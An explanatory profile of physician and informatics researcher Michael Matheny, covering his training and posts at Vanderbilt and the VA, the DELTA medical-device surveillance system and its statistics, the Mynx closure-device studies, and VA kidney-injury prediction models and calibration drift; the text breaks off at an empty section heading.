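# Michael Matheny: physician and informatics researcher at Vanderbilt and the VA

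## Who is Michael Matheny, and how did he come to medical informatics?

Michael Matheny is an American physician and researcher in Nashville, Tennessee. He uses patient records and statistical software to detect harm from medical devices and drugs and to estimate patients' risks. He is professor of biomedical informatics, medicine and biostatistics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where he directs the Center for Improving the Public's Health through Informatics (CIPHI). He also works part-time as a primary care physician and does much of his research at the VA Tennessee Valley Healthcare System, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health service for military veterans.

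Biomedical informatics is the study of how clinicians and researchers record, organise, analyse and use health data. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes it as the field that connects health data, biomedical evidence and computation, in a 2026 article on Peter Embí, a former chair of Matheny's department. Much of its material comes from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, treatments and clinical notes. Matheny has worked both with data that programs can read easily, such as a laboratory value in its own field, and with the sentences doctors type, which make up much of the rest of the record. To use those sentences as data, researchers need natural language processing, software that extracts facts from free text.

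The field also concerns the people who use the software. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *2024 + 2025 Year in Review* recounts a 1994 pilot in which physicians on two hospital units had to enter their own orders into a computer and fell behind on their patient visits. Randolph Miller, who had just arrived to lead informatics at Vanderbilt, and a fellow, Antoine Geissbuhler, temporarily worked as unit clerks to see what was going wrong. They then built a replacement system with doctors and nurses sitting beside them at the screen. Matheny joined the same department in 2007.

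### Training in Kentucky, Indianapolis and Boston

Matheny's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering from the University of Kentucky in 1997 and a student research post at an energy research centre in Lexington. He stayed at Kentucky for medical school, received his MD in 2001, and trained in internal medicine at St. Vincent Hospital in Indianapolis until 2004.

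Informatics first appears in his record during that residency. In November 2003 he presented a study to the Indiana chapter of the American College of Physicians, comparing documentation and patient outcomes under paper and electronic records in a resident-run clinic. The chapter gave him first place for a research abstract that year.

He went to Boston in 2004 and spent three years at the Decision Systems Group, part of Brigham and Women's Hospital with ties to the joint Harvard–MIT Division of Health Sciences and Technology. He was a fellow of the National Library of Medicine, the federal library that is the main US funder of research training in informatics. During the fellowship he earned a master's in biomedical informatics from MIT in 2006 and a master's in public health from Harvard in 2007, and saw patients in an urgent care clinic one day a week. He has an MD but lists no PhD, and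 his research training in informatics consisted of the fellowship and the MIT degree.

One of his projects from those years dealt with reporting errors that arose because a hospital's order-entry system and its radiology system did not share information. Another was a study of whether patients were more satisfied when their doctors used software to manage test results. Two other subjects became lasting interests. In 2006 he gave a guest lecture at MIT on calibration, the agreement between the risks a model predicts and the rates at which outcomes occur, and in November 2007 he presented an automated tool for monitoring rare harms from medical devices.

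Lucila Ohno-Machado, a physician with a PhD, supervised the fellowship. She later led grants to help institutions analyse health data together while protecting patients' privacy. The largest that Matheny lists was for pSCANNER, a network meant to connect data on more than 21 million patients from three existing networks, including the VA's. Matheny led his site's part in that project and in two of her earlier ones.

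Frederic Resnic, Matheny's adviser for his master's degree at MIT, is an interventional cardiologist, a doctor who treats the heart through catheters threaded into blood vessels. Resnic studies the safety of the devices that such doctors implant. Their collaboration became the longest-running of Matheny's career, and they were sharing federal grants on device surveillance nearly two decades after the degree.

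### Two employers in one city

Matheny started at both Vanderbilt and the VA in 2007. At Vanderbilt he was first an instructor, with a primary appointment in general internal medicine and a secondary one in biomedical informatics. He became an assistant professor in both in 2009 and added an appointment in biostatistics in 2010. Vanderbilt promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2017, and by then informatics was his primary department and medicine a secondary one. He has been a full professor in all three since 2022.

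He directed Vanderbilt's Center for Population Health Informatics from 2015 to 2019, when a new centre, CIPHI, replaced it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC forms new Center for Improving the Public's Health Using Informatics (CIPHI)* (2019) announced that June that Matheny and Melissa McPheeters would direct the centre together and that it would connect public health agencies with health care. A decade earlier, McPheeters had led the methods and Matheny the clinical content of a federally funded review of tools for predicting cardiovascular disease. Matheny has been sole director since 2021.

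He worked at the VA at the same time, starting as a staff physician in the Nashville VA's geriatric research centre and becoming associate director of its informatics fellowship in 2010. From October 2015 he led the local part of the VA Informatics and Computing Infrastructure (VINCI), which gives VA researchers access to national patient data and computing.

Matheny's newest VA post dates from 2024, when the department chose Nashville for one of its 20 health systems research centres. The centre, VETWISE-LHS, is modelled on a learning health system, in which staff build research into daily care so that findings reach patients sooner. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Roumie to direct new Center of Innovation for Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), Matheny is one of two associate directors under Christianne Roumie and leads the core group that provides informatics and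 data science to the centre's 36 scientists.

Holding posts at both places is common in Nashville. Roumie and the other associate director, Lucy Spalluto, are also Vanderbilt professors, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes CIPHI as strongly affiliated with the VA system. Grants divide up much of a researcher's week, each covering a stated share of working time that funders call effort. In Matheny's CV, those shares range from 5% on a colleague's project to 40% on a short one of his own. VA grants can also fund work done mainly at Vanderbilt, such as a project to give emergency and other acute care clinicians feedback on their prescribing.

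From 2007 to 2023, Matheny supervised internal medicine residents in clinic, and at times residents and students joined him on the VA's wards.

### The career development award

In September 2009 the VA gave Matheny, then a staff physician, a five-year career development award of $793,750. It covered 36% of his effort until August 2014 and did more than any other grant to make him an independent investigator. Ted Speroff and Robert Dittus were his mentors. The award's stated aim was to develop and pilot an automated system to monitor VA records for drugs damaging patients' kidneys.

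The plan had five parts, each building on the one before. Matheny would review the known risk factors for acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden fall in kidney function, and validate a way of extracting VA data and preparing them for surveillance. He would then test established and experimental detection methods on past records from the VA's regional network. A fourth study would build a model to predict AKI. Surveillance needs such a model to adjust for risk, because otherwise a drug that doctors give mostly to very sick patients will look dangerous even if it is harmless. The last study would run the whole system on old data as though they were arriving live.

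Abby Woodruff, a VA public affairs specialist, writes in *Tennessee Valley Researcher Inducted into the Esteemed National Academy of Medicine* that Matheny has been a VA-funded investigator since 2009. His CV puts the start slightly earlier, in 2008, when he led a six-month, $123,000 VA project on software that could read microbiology reports and flag contaminated blood cultures. Woodruff also writes that his career began in the Consortium for Healthcare Informatics Research, a VA programme. He spoke to the consortium in August 2009 about lessons from applying natural language processing to VA data, and from 2010 he co-led a subcontract from it for a tool to help people annotate notes about post-traumatic stress disorder.

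### Which posts he holds now

Published biographies of Matheny differ, mostly because some are old. The page headings of his CV are dated January 2023, but it includes entries up to September 2024. The American Society for Clinical Investigation (ASCI) profile still lists him as an associate professor and co-director of CIPHI. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) credits him with over 140 peer-reviewed papers, while Woodruff counts more than 240.

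A 2026 speaker biography for the Joint Meeting, a conference of physician-scientists, lists Matheny's professorships, CIPHI directorship and part-time VA practice. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Leadership*, an undated page that must be later than mid-2024, adds the VETWISE-LHS post and lists him as co-director of the VA informatics fellowship, while older pages list him as associate director.

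His current position at VINCI is less clear. The National Academy of Medicine called him its associate director in October 2025, but the title does not appear on the *Leadership* page. He lists himself as head of VINCI's local site under funding that runs to September 2027, so he probably still does the work, even if he no longer holds the title.

### Honours

The National Academy of Medicine is a US body of elected experts that advises on health and medicine. On 20 October 2025 it announced 90 new regular members, including Matheny, and 10 new international members. The academy cited his "groundbreaking research in the use of informatics in veteran health care" and his work on automated safety surveillance of medical products. It also credited him with using AI to create new surveillance algorithms and showing that they improved device surveillance and quality assurance.

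The Academy announces new members at one annual meeting and formally inducts them at the next (AMIA, 2025). Matheny's induction was therefore due at the 2026 meeting, although Woodruff's headline describes him as "inducted".

Matheny told Woodruff that the honour recognised "the sum product of work that has occurred over multiple research projects" with many collaborators. His research also extends beyond the VA. His grants include work at Vanderbilt for Sentinel, the Food and Drug Administration's programme for monitoring medical products, and a contract with Resnic that used a Massachusetts cardiology database. Stokes Peebles, who heads research at the Tennessee Valley system, therefore overstated the case in calling the research "completely Veteran-based" because it draws on the VA's electronic record system. Woodruff reports a more measured account from Matheny, who said the VA's decades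 of investment in electronic records, and later in VINCI, had made his career in informatics easier.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also named him a fellow in March 2026. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Six Vanderbilt faculty named honorary fellows of prestigious scientific society* (2026) lists him in the 2025 class of 449, cited for "distinguished contributions to the field of biomedical informatics, nephrology, and medical device safety". Although he is a general internist, the citation includes nephrology, the medicine of the kidney, because so much of his research since the career award has concerned AKI. Societies in his own fields had elected him earlier: the American College of Medical Informatics in 2018, the American Society for Clinical Investigation in 2020, and AMIA, as a fellow, in 2022.

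### Mentoring

Several of the researchers Matheny has trained now work with him. Sharon Davis came to Vanderbilt as a graduate student, and he chaired her master's and then her doctoral committee from 2013 to 2019. In her last year she won AMIA's student paper competition. She is now on the Vanderbilt faculty, and in 2021 she, Matheny and Jeremiah Brown began jointly leading a federal grant to predict flare-ups of chronic lung disease.

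Matheny has also brought people in through the VA informatics fellowship. Sharidan Parr, a physician, held it from 2015 to 2018, and Matheny chaired her thesis committee. The International Medical Informatics Association named a paper from that period, with Parr as first author, among the year's best work on clinical information systems. Alvin Jeffery, a nurse with a PhD, followed a year after her. Matheny continued to mentor him after he joined Vanderbilt's nursing faculty, until Jeffery won a major grant of his own in 2022.

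These outcomes come from Matheny's own CV, which is likely to emphasize successes. Still, its table also lists people who left for clinical practice or industry, and an outside source confirms at least one of the working relationships. Michael Ward, an emergency physician whom Matheny mentored from 2018 to 2020, became his co-lead on the VA prescribing grant, and Woodruff names Ward as Matheny's partner in that research.

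## How has he tried to find unsafe medical devices after approval?

Post-market surveillance means watching for harm from a drug or device after regulators have approved it. Matheny began working on it during his Boston fellowship. He and Frederic Resnic developed DELTA (Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis), a program that searches patient records for devices with unusually high complication rates.

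### Trials, voluntary reports and registries

Before approval, companies usually test a device on too few patients, and for too short a time, to find an uncommon harm. Suppose a complication affects 0.8% of patients with existing devices and 1.2% with a new one. In a trial with 500 patients in each group, researchers would expect four cases in one group and six in the other, a gap that chance often produces. Once doctors have used the new device on 70,000 people, the same difference amounts to about 280 extra complications. Serious problems do surface after approval. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on a JAMA study in which more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices from the previous decade had serious recalls.

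The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied mainly on reports of individual cases, collected in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices must report suspected malfunctions and injuries, while clinicians and patients may report them voluntarily, according to *Adverse events associated with full-thickness resection devices in gastrointestinal endoscopy*. Many cases go unreported, and *Post-marketing surveillance in the published medical and grey literature* lists some of the reasons: people cannot tie the injury to a particular device, do not know where to report it, or worry about liability. The reports also don't show how many times a device was used. Fifty reports of bleeding would be alarming if doctors had used the device 1,000 times, but perhaps unremarkable if they had used it 100,000 times.

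Hospitals enter every patient who has a given procedure into a clinical registry, whether or not anything went wrong, so researchers can compare complication rates between devices at regular intervals without waiting for anyone to complain. Matheny sees much of the value of this approach, called active surveillance, in its speed. In VUMC News' *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance* (2017), he explained that a company may begin altering a device within two or three years of its launch. If evidence of harm comes later, the company can argue that the evidence applies to a product it no longer sells.

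### How DELTA works

To start a DELTA study, a user chooses the device, the outcome to watch for, the patient characteristics that affect risk, and the surveillance period. Matheny told VUMC News that he had in mind a user who knows statistics but may not program, working with a clinician. Hospitals or a registry then send in new records on a schedule, with names and other identifying details removed.

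DELTA can then adjust for differences in risk between patients, either with a model that estimates each patient's risk or by pairing patients who received the device with similar patients who received another. It repeats the analysis whenever data arrive, adjusts for the repeated testing, and emails the user if the complication rate crosses a preset limit. Users can copy a finished set-up and change the device or outcome. Matheny said a single study would not have been "a big deal", and spoke of running 10, 20 or 50 at once.

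Early funders included the FDA, through a research contract, and the National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to slides published by Brookings (2012). The William M. Wood Foundation and the VA contributed later, the VA partly through Matheny's career development award. FDA staff also co-authored the main studies, so the agency helped produce the evidence for a system it might one day use.

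Resnic and Matheny applied for a patent on parts of DELTA with Richard Cope, but their rights belonged to Brigham and Women's Hospital and they expected no income from it. By 2017 the software was free and open-source. In 2011 Resnic disclosed modest consulting income from four device companies, and Matheny reported none.

### The sequential test

One of DELTA's methods is the risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues had proposed for monitoring medical results. Matheny was first author, with Normand and colleagues, of *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (2011), which set out the test's formulas and applied them to real patient data within DELTA.

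The test weighs two explanations against each other after every case. Either patients are having complications at the rate a prediction model expects, or the odds of a complication are R times higher. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) If a patient's expected risk is p, multiplying the odds by R changes the risk to Rp/(1 − p + Rp). A complication is therefore R/(1 − p + Rp) times as likely under the second explanation as under the first. For an uneventful case the ratio is 1/(1 − p + Rp). The test adds the natural logarithm of the relevant ratio to a running score:

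- a complication adds ln(R/(1 − p + Rp));
- an uneventful case adds ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)), which is slightly negative when R is above 1.

The alert line depends on the error rates the user will accept. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real problem, it sits at ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. A lower line, at ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, marks where the test rejects the hypothesis that the odds are R times higher.

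If a device has an expected complication rate of 2% (p = 0.02) and a user wants to know whether the odds have doubled (R = 2), each complication adds 0.673 to the score and each uneventful case subtracts 0.020. After 8 complications in 100 patients, the score is 8 × 0.673 − 92 × 0.020, or about 3.57 using the unrounded weights, which is above the alert line. Seven complications would give 2.87, just below the line. With no complications, the score would reach the lower line after 114 patients.

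Eight complications when the model predicted two is an extreme case. If the odds had exactly doubled, about four patients in 100 would have complications and the score would rise by only 0.74 per 100 patients, so an alert would usually take several hundred patients. The score adjusts for each patient's expected risk through p. A complication in a patient with an expected risk of 20% adds 0.51 instead of 0.67, because it is less surprising. Matheny and colleagues divide the scores and both lines by ln(R), which moves their alert line to 4.17 but doesn't change any of the results.

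In the 2011 paper, Matheny and colleagues applied the test to hospitals rather than devices, using data on 23,020 people admitted for coronary bypass surgery in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. They looked for a doubling in the odds of death within 30 days, re-estimated the risk model each month from the preceding 11 months, and compared the alerts with the state's annual reports. The state had singled out two hospitals on five occasions. The test flagged all five and raised one false alarm.

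The benefit would have been earlier warning, since the public did not learn of the first hospital's poor results until at least two years after the surgery. But state staff had checked the records by hand before Matheny's team used them, and a live system would have to work with rougher data. The team acknowledged that this made the accuracy figures optimistic. Five true cases is also a small number for judging a method.

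Matheny and Resnic had earlier used the same test to monitor patient death rates for individual heart-catheter operators and their hospitals. They used matching instead for their two best-known device studies.

### The device studies of 2010 and 2017

Matching relies on a propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics would receive one device rather than another. Researchers pair each patient who received the device under study with one who had nearly the same score but received an alternative, then compare complications in the two groups.

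Resnic, Gross and colleagues (2010), in *Automated surveillance to detect postprocedure safety signals of approved cardiovascular devices*, applied this to seven new devices in the Massachusetts part of CathPCI, a national registry of heart-catheter procedures. They ran 21 safety analyses covering 74,427 consecutive procedures from April 2003 to September 2007. Three analyses produced lasting alerts. Two were for the Taxus Express2, a stent that releases a drug to keep the artery open, and one was for the Angio-Seal STS, which closes the hole that a catheter leaves in an artery.

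Amit Kumar and colleagues tested DELTA on 23,805 patients at five Massachusetts sites and concluded that it could work across separate hospitals in near real time, according to HealthDay's *Prospective Safety Surveillance of Medical Devices Feasible* (2014).

The national test used another closure device, the Mynx. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) matched 73,124 patients who received the Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013 with the same number who received alternatives. The first alert came after three quarterly batches of data, or nine months. Matheny told VUMC News that this was "quick enough" for the FDA to act on.

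| Study | Device | Outcome | Risk with device | Risk with alternatives | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Taxus Express2 | Heart attack after the procedure | 2.87% | 2.25% | 1.28 |
| 2010 | Taxus Express2 | Any major cardiac event | 4.24% | 3.50% | 1.21 |
| 2010 | Angio-Seal STS | Major vascular complication | 1.09% | 0.72% | 1.51 |
| 2017 | Mynx | Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 |
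| 2017 | Mynx | Bleeding at the puncture site | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 |
| 2017 | Mynx | Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 |

None of these devices came close to doubling the risk. A sequential test set to detect a doubling (R = 2) would tend to clear a stent with a true odds ratio of 1.28. Matheny and colleagues had noted in 2011 that the test can miss increases smaller than the one it is set to detect.

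For an individual patient the differences are small. VUMC News gives the risks of a vascular complication as 1.21% and 0.76%, or about one extra complication for every 220 people who received a Mynx. The relative risk was higher in women, people with diabetes and those aged 70 or over. Doctors already suspected the Mynx when the study began, so the study showed that DELTA could confirm a suspicion quickly. It is weaker evidence that DELTA would detect a dangerous device that nobody suspected.

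Resnic was first author of both papers. Matheny was last author, a position that in medicine usually goes to a senior investigator. The Mynx was still on the market when the second paper appeared. Matheny expected doctors to use it less and said that, all else being equal, they should choose another device.

In a follow-up, *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues examined how much sooner the alert could have come. They added older cases, going back to July 2009, and reran the surveillance as though it had begun then. The alert appeared in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the original study. Doctors implanted 24,949 of the devices in the year between the two alerts. Matheny helped to design the study, analyse the data and draft the paper.

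The paper also estimates that a recall at the first alert might have prevented between 952 and 1,035 complications. That looks too high, because the Mynx added about 0.47 percentage points of risk, or roughly 520 extra complications across all 109,857 recipients in the study, including those treated before the alert. The estimate seems to count every complication in later Mynx patients, including those that would have happened with another device.

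### Confounding, repeated testing and data quality

Matching can balance only what the registry records. Majithia and colleagues matched patients on 15 variables, including age, sex, diabetes, kidney function and the urgency of the procedure. They had no information on exactly where the doctor had punctured the artery, and they accept that such gaps could explain part of the difference. In 2017, Resnic and colleagues repeated the analysis on 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015, and every alert appeared again. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against confounding, because doctors who chose the Mynx for difficult arteries in 2012 may have continued to do so.

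Outside evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. *Femoral Artery Closure Devices vs Manual Compression During Cardiac Catheterization* found more haematomas, or pockets of leaked blood, with the Mynx than with two rival devices after coronary procedures. *Comparison of MynxGrip vascular closure device and manual compression*, a randomised trial, compared the related MynxGrip with pressing on the artery by hand. Major vascular complications occurred only in the MynxGrip group, but they were too rare for the difference to be statistically significant.

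Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If researchers check a harmless device ten times as data build up, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they have roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing a "significant" result at some point. The alert lines in the sequential test account for this. In the Mynx studies, the team widened the confidence intervals with an adapted O'Brien–Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence at the early checks and less at later ones.

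Neither method solves the problem of testing many different questions at once, which DELTA makes easy. One or two false alerts would not have been surprising across the 21 analyses of 2010. Resnic and colleagues had planned extra checks for any alert, and the stent finding held up under these checks while the Angio-Seal finding did not. Matheny and colleagues argued in 2011 that surveillance should work like a screening test, accepting some false alarms in order to miss few real problems. That is reasonable as long as someone has time to investigate each alarm.

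CathPCI covers about 90% of US coronary stent and balloon procedures, and its staff run quality checks and audits. When an entry was missing, the Mynx team assumed the patient did not have the condition or, for a measurement, filled in the median. A larger gap is that the registry stops at discharge, so a patient who came back bleeding three days later would count as a success.

Other teams have run DELTA on different kinds of data. Robert Hauser and colleagues applied it to past records of the Sprint Fidelis, a defibrillator wire that its maker withdrew. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Use of an automated safety surveillance tool* reports that one analysis triggered an alert in July 2006, which lapsed in January 2007 and returned that June. *Testing a Cloud-Based Model for Active Surveillance of Medical Devices* (2024), by Drozda, Ssemaganda and colleagues, used electronic health records from two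 health systems to compare two stents in 4,336 patients. It found no significant difference between them, in line with earlier randomised trials. Resnic took part in that study, but Matheny did not.

Majithia and colleagues say that no one has fully settled how to respond to a valid alert. They suggest setting the thresholds for action in advance and requiring less proof when the harm is death. Responses could range from better training to a recall.

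### Faulty device or inexperienced operator?

Doctors get better at using a new device with practice, so training may be the right response to complications more often than the complication rate alone suggests. After the launch of the Cypher stent, reports of blood clots and deaths raised doubts about its safety. Investigators found that some doctors were not following the instructions on size and use, and the FDA reminded doctors of them instead of recalling the stent. Davis, Ssemaganda and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating complex patient populations with hierarchical learning effects to support methods development*, give this as the reason for separating harm caused by a device from harm caused by doctors' inexperience with it.

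The Mynx studies did not separate the device's own risk from the effect of operators' inexperience with it, because none of the 15 matching variables measured how often the operator had used the device before. But the alerts returned in 2014 and 2015, when many operators would have had years of practice, so inexperience is unlikely to fully explain them.

In real records nobody knows how much harm came from the device and how much from inexperience, so there is no answer against which to check a new method. Davis and colleagues therefore wrote software that creates simulated patients, with the answer fixed in advance. Resnic and Matheny shared the last-author position. The program draws patients with realistic combinations of age, illness and test results, assigns them to operators and hospitals, and gives each either a new treatment or an established one. Each patient then has three separate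 chances of harm:

- one from their own condition and the treatment;
- one from the operator's inexperience, which shrinks with every case the operator does;
- one from the hospital's inexperience, which usually shrinks more slowly.

The program calculates a patient's total risk from the chances of avoiding each harm, which it multiplies together. If the three risks are 5%, 2% and 1%, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 7.8%. Once the operator and hospital have mastered the device, the total falls to 5%. An analyst who looked only at the early patients would attribute the full 7.8% to the device.

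The team generated 38,988 datasets with different settings, averaging 4,798 patients each, and checked that they could recover the effects they had put in. Their confidence intervals contained the true treatment effect in 94.1% of datasets. In the smallest datasets, the estimates tended to exaggerate the danger of the new treatment, which is a drawback for surveillance that aims to catch problems early. The simulation also simplifies real hospitals by assigning patients to operators at random and assuming that a hospital's characteristics don't affect how quickly an operator learns.

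Two groups of collaborators have since tested methods on simulated patients modelled on VA data, without knowing the answers in advance. *A machine learning framework to adjust for learning effects* (January 2025), by Koola, Ramesh and colleagues with Matheny as last author, tested a method that combines many small decision trees. The method correctly identified whether learning effects were present in 93.6% of 2,494 datasets and whether the device was unsafe in 93.4%. A version that ignored learning effects was significantly worse at identifying whether the device was unsafe.

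In *A Statistical Framework to Detect and Quantify Operator-Learning Curves*, which credits Matheny and Resnic as equal contributors, Ssemaganda, Davis and colleagues (2025) used flexible regression curves to look for learning. The method detected learning in 90% of the datasets that contained it and correctly ruled it out in 88% of those that did not. The 88% figure is less certain because only 192 of the 2,483 datasets had no learning in them. Half of the datasets had more than 218,000 cases, whereas the matched Mynx comparison had about 146,000 in total after almost three years of national data. Ssemaganda and colleagues call for tests on real clinical data as the next step.

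### Surgical mesh and long-term harm

Most of the complications in the heart studies appeared within days. Surgical mesh is harder to monitor because it can wear through tissue or cause pain years after the operation, when the patient may be seeing a different doctor in a different health system. Matheny's CV lists a 2019 project for the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST) on synthetic mid-urethral slings, strips of mesh that surgeons place under the urethra to treat stress incontinence in women. Drozda and colleagues tested DELTA in the same programme. Matheny presented the sling work at an FDA-linked conference in December 2020 and in a NEST webinar in January 2022.

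Routine records can show long-term harm from a sling only if they identify the exact product, follow the patient for years, and connect a later operation to the original one. The last step is difficult even for stents. *Attribution of Adverse Events Following Coronary Stent Placement* traced 33,174 repeat procedures from Medicare bills back to the CathPCI registry and could confirm that 51% involved the same artery as the first stent. Counting every repeat procedure as a stent failure would have meant blaming the stent for many problems that arose elsewhere in the heart.

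## What has he done with VA patient records and prediction models?

Records from a health system that treats the same people for decades can fill some of these gaps. The VA pools electronic records from its hospitals and clinics across the United States, so a researcher can follow a veteran from a clinic visit to an operation, and then to an admission in another state years later. The records also contain far more detail than a bill for the same visit.

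Matheny has used VA patient records most often to study acute kidney injury (AKI). AKI is common in hospital patients, a routine blood test detects it, and doctors can prevent some cases if they know who is at risk.

### Converting the records to a shared format

Hospitals name the same test in different ways, so the pooled records are not uniform. Matheny leads the team within VINCI that converts the VA's data to the OMOP common data model, a shared format that lets the same analysis run at different institutions.

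One hospital might file a blood test result of 1.4 for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, under "CREAT" and another under "CREATININE, SERUM". The conversion program looks up the local name in a mapping table and finds the matching entry, 2160-0, in LOINC, an international catalogue of laboratory tests. OMOP has its own number for that entry, 3016723, and another for the unit, milligrams per decilitre. The program writes both OMOP numbers into a new row of OMOP's measurement table, with the value 1.4, the date, and links to the patient and the hospital stay. It also keeps the original name so that someone can check the mapping later.

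An analyst who wants every serum creatinine result can now search for one number instead of hundreds of local names. But a mapping mistake can be hard to spot. If one hospital's urine tests were mapped to the serum number, its patients would seem to have severe kidney disease, because creatinine is around a hundred times more concentrated in urine. The link to the hospital stay also matters, because analysts can't tell whether a patient developed AKI in hospital without knowing when the admission began. Matheny gave a VA seminar on that problem in 2018.

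The work began with pSCANNER, the research network he joined with Lucila Ohno-Machado. In OHDSI's *Collaborator Spotlight*, Matheny recalls that Scott DuVall, the director of VINCI, recruited his team in 2015 to turn the research project into a service for VA investigators nationwide. More recently, the VA's move to a new record system from Oracle Cerner has required converting a second kind of source data. Matheny presented a prototype of that conversion in September 2022.

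OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) is an international network of researchers who use OMOP. Its members can send an analysis to each institution, which runs it on its own data, and then combine the results. Matheny says taking part shows the VA where veterans' care resembles care elsewhere and where it differs.

### The 2015 models of AKI risk

Matheny's group built its models of hospital-acquired acute kidney injury (AKI) from 1,620,898 admissions to 116 VA hospitals between 2003 and 2012. The models predicted three outcomes: AKI of stage 1 or worse, stage 2 or worse, and AKI that required dialysis. Stage 1 starts with a rise in creatinine of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre or 50%, and stage 2 with a doubling.

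The group compared three ways of selecting predictors from the records: ordinary logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight; the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors; and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Significant predictors included some anti-inflammatory painkillers, blood pressure drugs, antibiotics and intravenous fluids given in the first 48 hours. These treatments are attractive targets because doctors can change them, but the association does not prove that the treatments caused the injury.

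All three methods were moderately good at ranking patients by risk. The usual measure is the c-statistic, or AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops AKI than to one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models scored about 0.75 for stage 1 or worse, 0.72 for stage 2 or worse and 0.82 for dialysis.

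### Ranking patients correctly with the wrong risks

The c-statistic measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients. A model can do that well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it predicts 100 events in 1,000 patients and only 60 occur:

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted events | Actual events | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 4% | 20 | 12 | 2.4% |
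| Middle | 300 | 10% | 30 | 18 | 6% |
| High | 200 | 25% | 50 | 30 | 15% |

The model ranks the groups correctly, with a c-statistic of 0.71. It would have been 0.72 if all 100 events had happened, so someone checking only that number would notice almost nothing. But a hospital that gives a preventive treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will treat 200 people whose true risk is 15%.

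Real models fail in this way. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a 2026 study of thyroid cancer, reports a c-statistic near 0.90 in patients from outside the original hospital, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 the model predicted. Predictions can also have the wrong spread. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a model may be accurate for medium-risk patients while giving others risks too close to 0% or 100%.

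### Calibration drift

A prediction model's calibration may worsen over time. Sharon Davis studied this with Matheny, using VA admissions. In her master's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis compared seven regression and machine learning methods for predicting acute kidney injury (AKI) and death within 30 days of admission. She and her colleagues built the AKI models on 2003 admissions and tested them on later patients, up to 2012.

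The c-statistics stayed at around 0.75 throughout, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), an independent paper that uses the study as an example. Calibration got worse in every model, with risk increasingly overestimated. Over the same years the AKI rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. The fall in the rate alone would have caused overestimation, because a model still tuned to 2003 would predict 77 cases per 1,000 admissions where 62 occurred.

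Random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regressions, though the random forests in the 2015 work had the poorest calibration to begin with. Davis found that the AKI models diverged from one another when the links between predictors and AKI changed. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, the paper from this work, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) recommended updating models when performance drops quickly, instead of relying only on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule.

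### How far to update, and when

There are several ways to repair a drifting model. A simple correction works on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing only *a* multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. In the example above, a factor of 0.56 would bring the expected events in the three groups to about 11, 17 and 31, close to the 12, 18 and 30 that occurred. Changing *b* as well alters the spread of the predictions. The most drastic option is to refit the model by estimating every weight again from new patients, but if there are few of them, the new weights may reflect chance.

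In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019), Davis, Greevy and colleagues devised a test for choosing among these options. It favours the simplest update that performs about as well as the more complex ones, allowing for the number of new patients. In simulations, the test usually selected no update when nothing had changed, a change to *a* when only the event rate had changed, and refitting when the links between predictors and outcome had changed. On two models based on VA admissions, it sometimes chose a simpler update than later results would have justified when the set of new patients was small.

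The group's 2020 system determines when to look for a problem, which the test does not do. As each patient's outcome arrives, the system slightly adjusts a curve that relates predicted risks to actual ones and records how far the current prediction lies from the curve. It keeps these errors in a window of recent patients and compares the older part of the window with the newer part. If the errors have grown by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part and sends an alert. Data from the remaining patients can then be used to update the model.

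The system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the remaining window consisted mostly of patients treated after the change. Vanderbilt University Medical Center described the system as a warning system for the hospital staff who maintain such software. Davis's doctoral dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), uses it alongside the 2019 test. The detector determines when to update a model and which data to use, and the test determines how much to change the model.

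Even a good detector has to wait for outcomes, which takes days for AKI but years for some diseases. And if doctors act on a warning and prevent the injury, the model will appear to have overestimated the risk. An automatic update could then lower the predictions for the patients whom the warnings helped.

Outside work has since supported the focus on calibration. *Validation is not enough*, a July 2026 study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration deteriorated before discrimination did. The decline was more closely associated with missing or delayed data than with changes in the patients, so a hospital may get an earlier warning by also watching its data feeds. Some drift is harmless, though; for example, if the treatment threshold is 20%, a patient's care is the same whether a model puts the risk at 40% or 35%.

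### IMPROVE AKI

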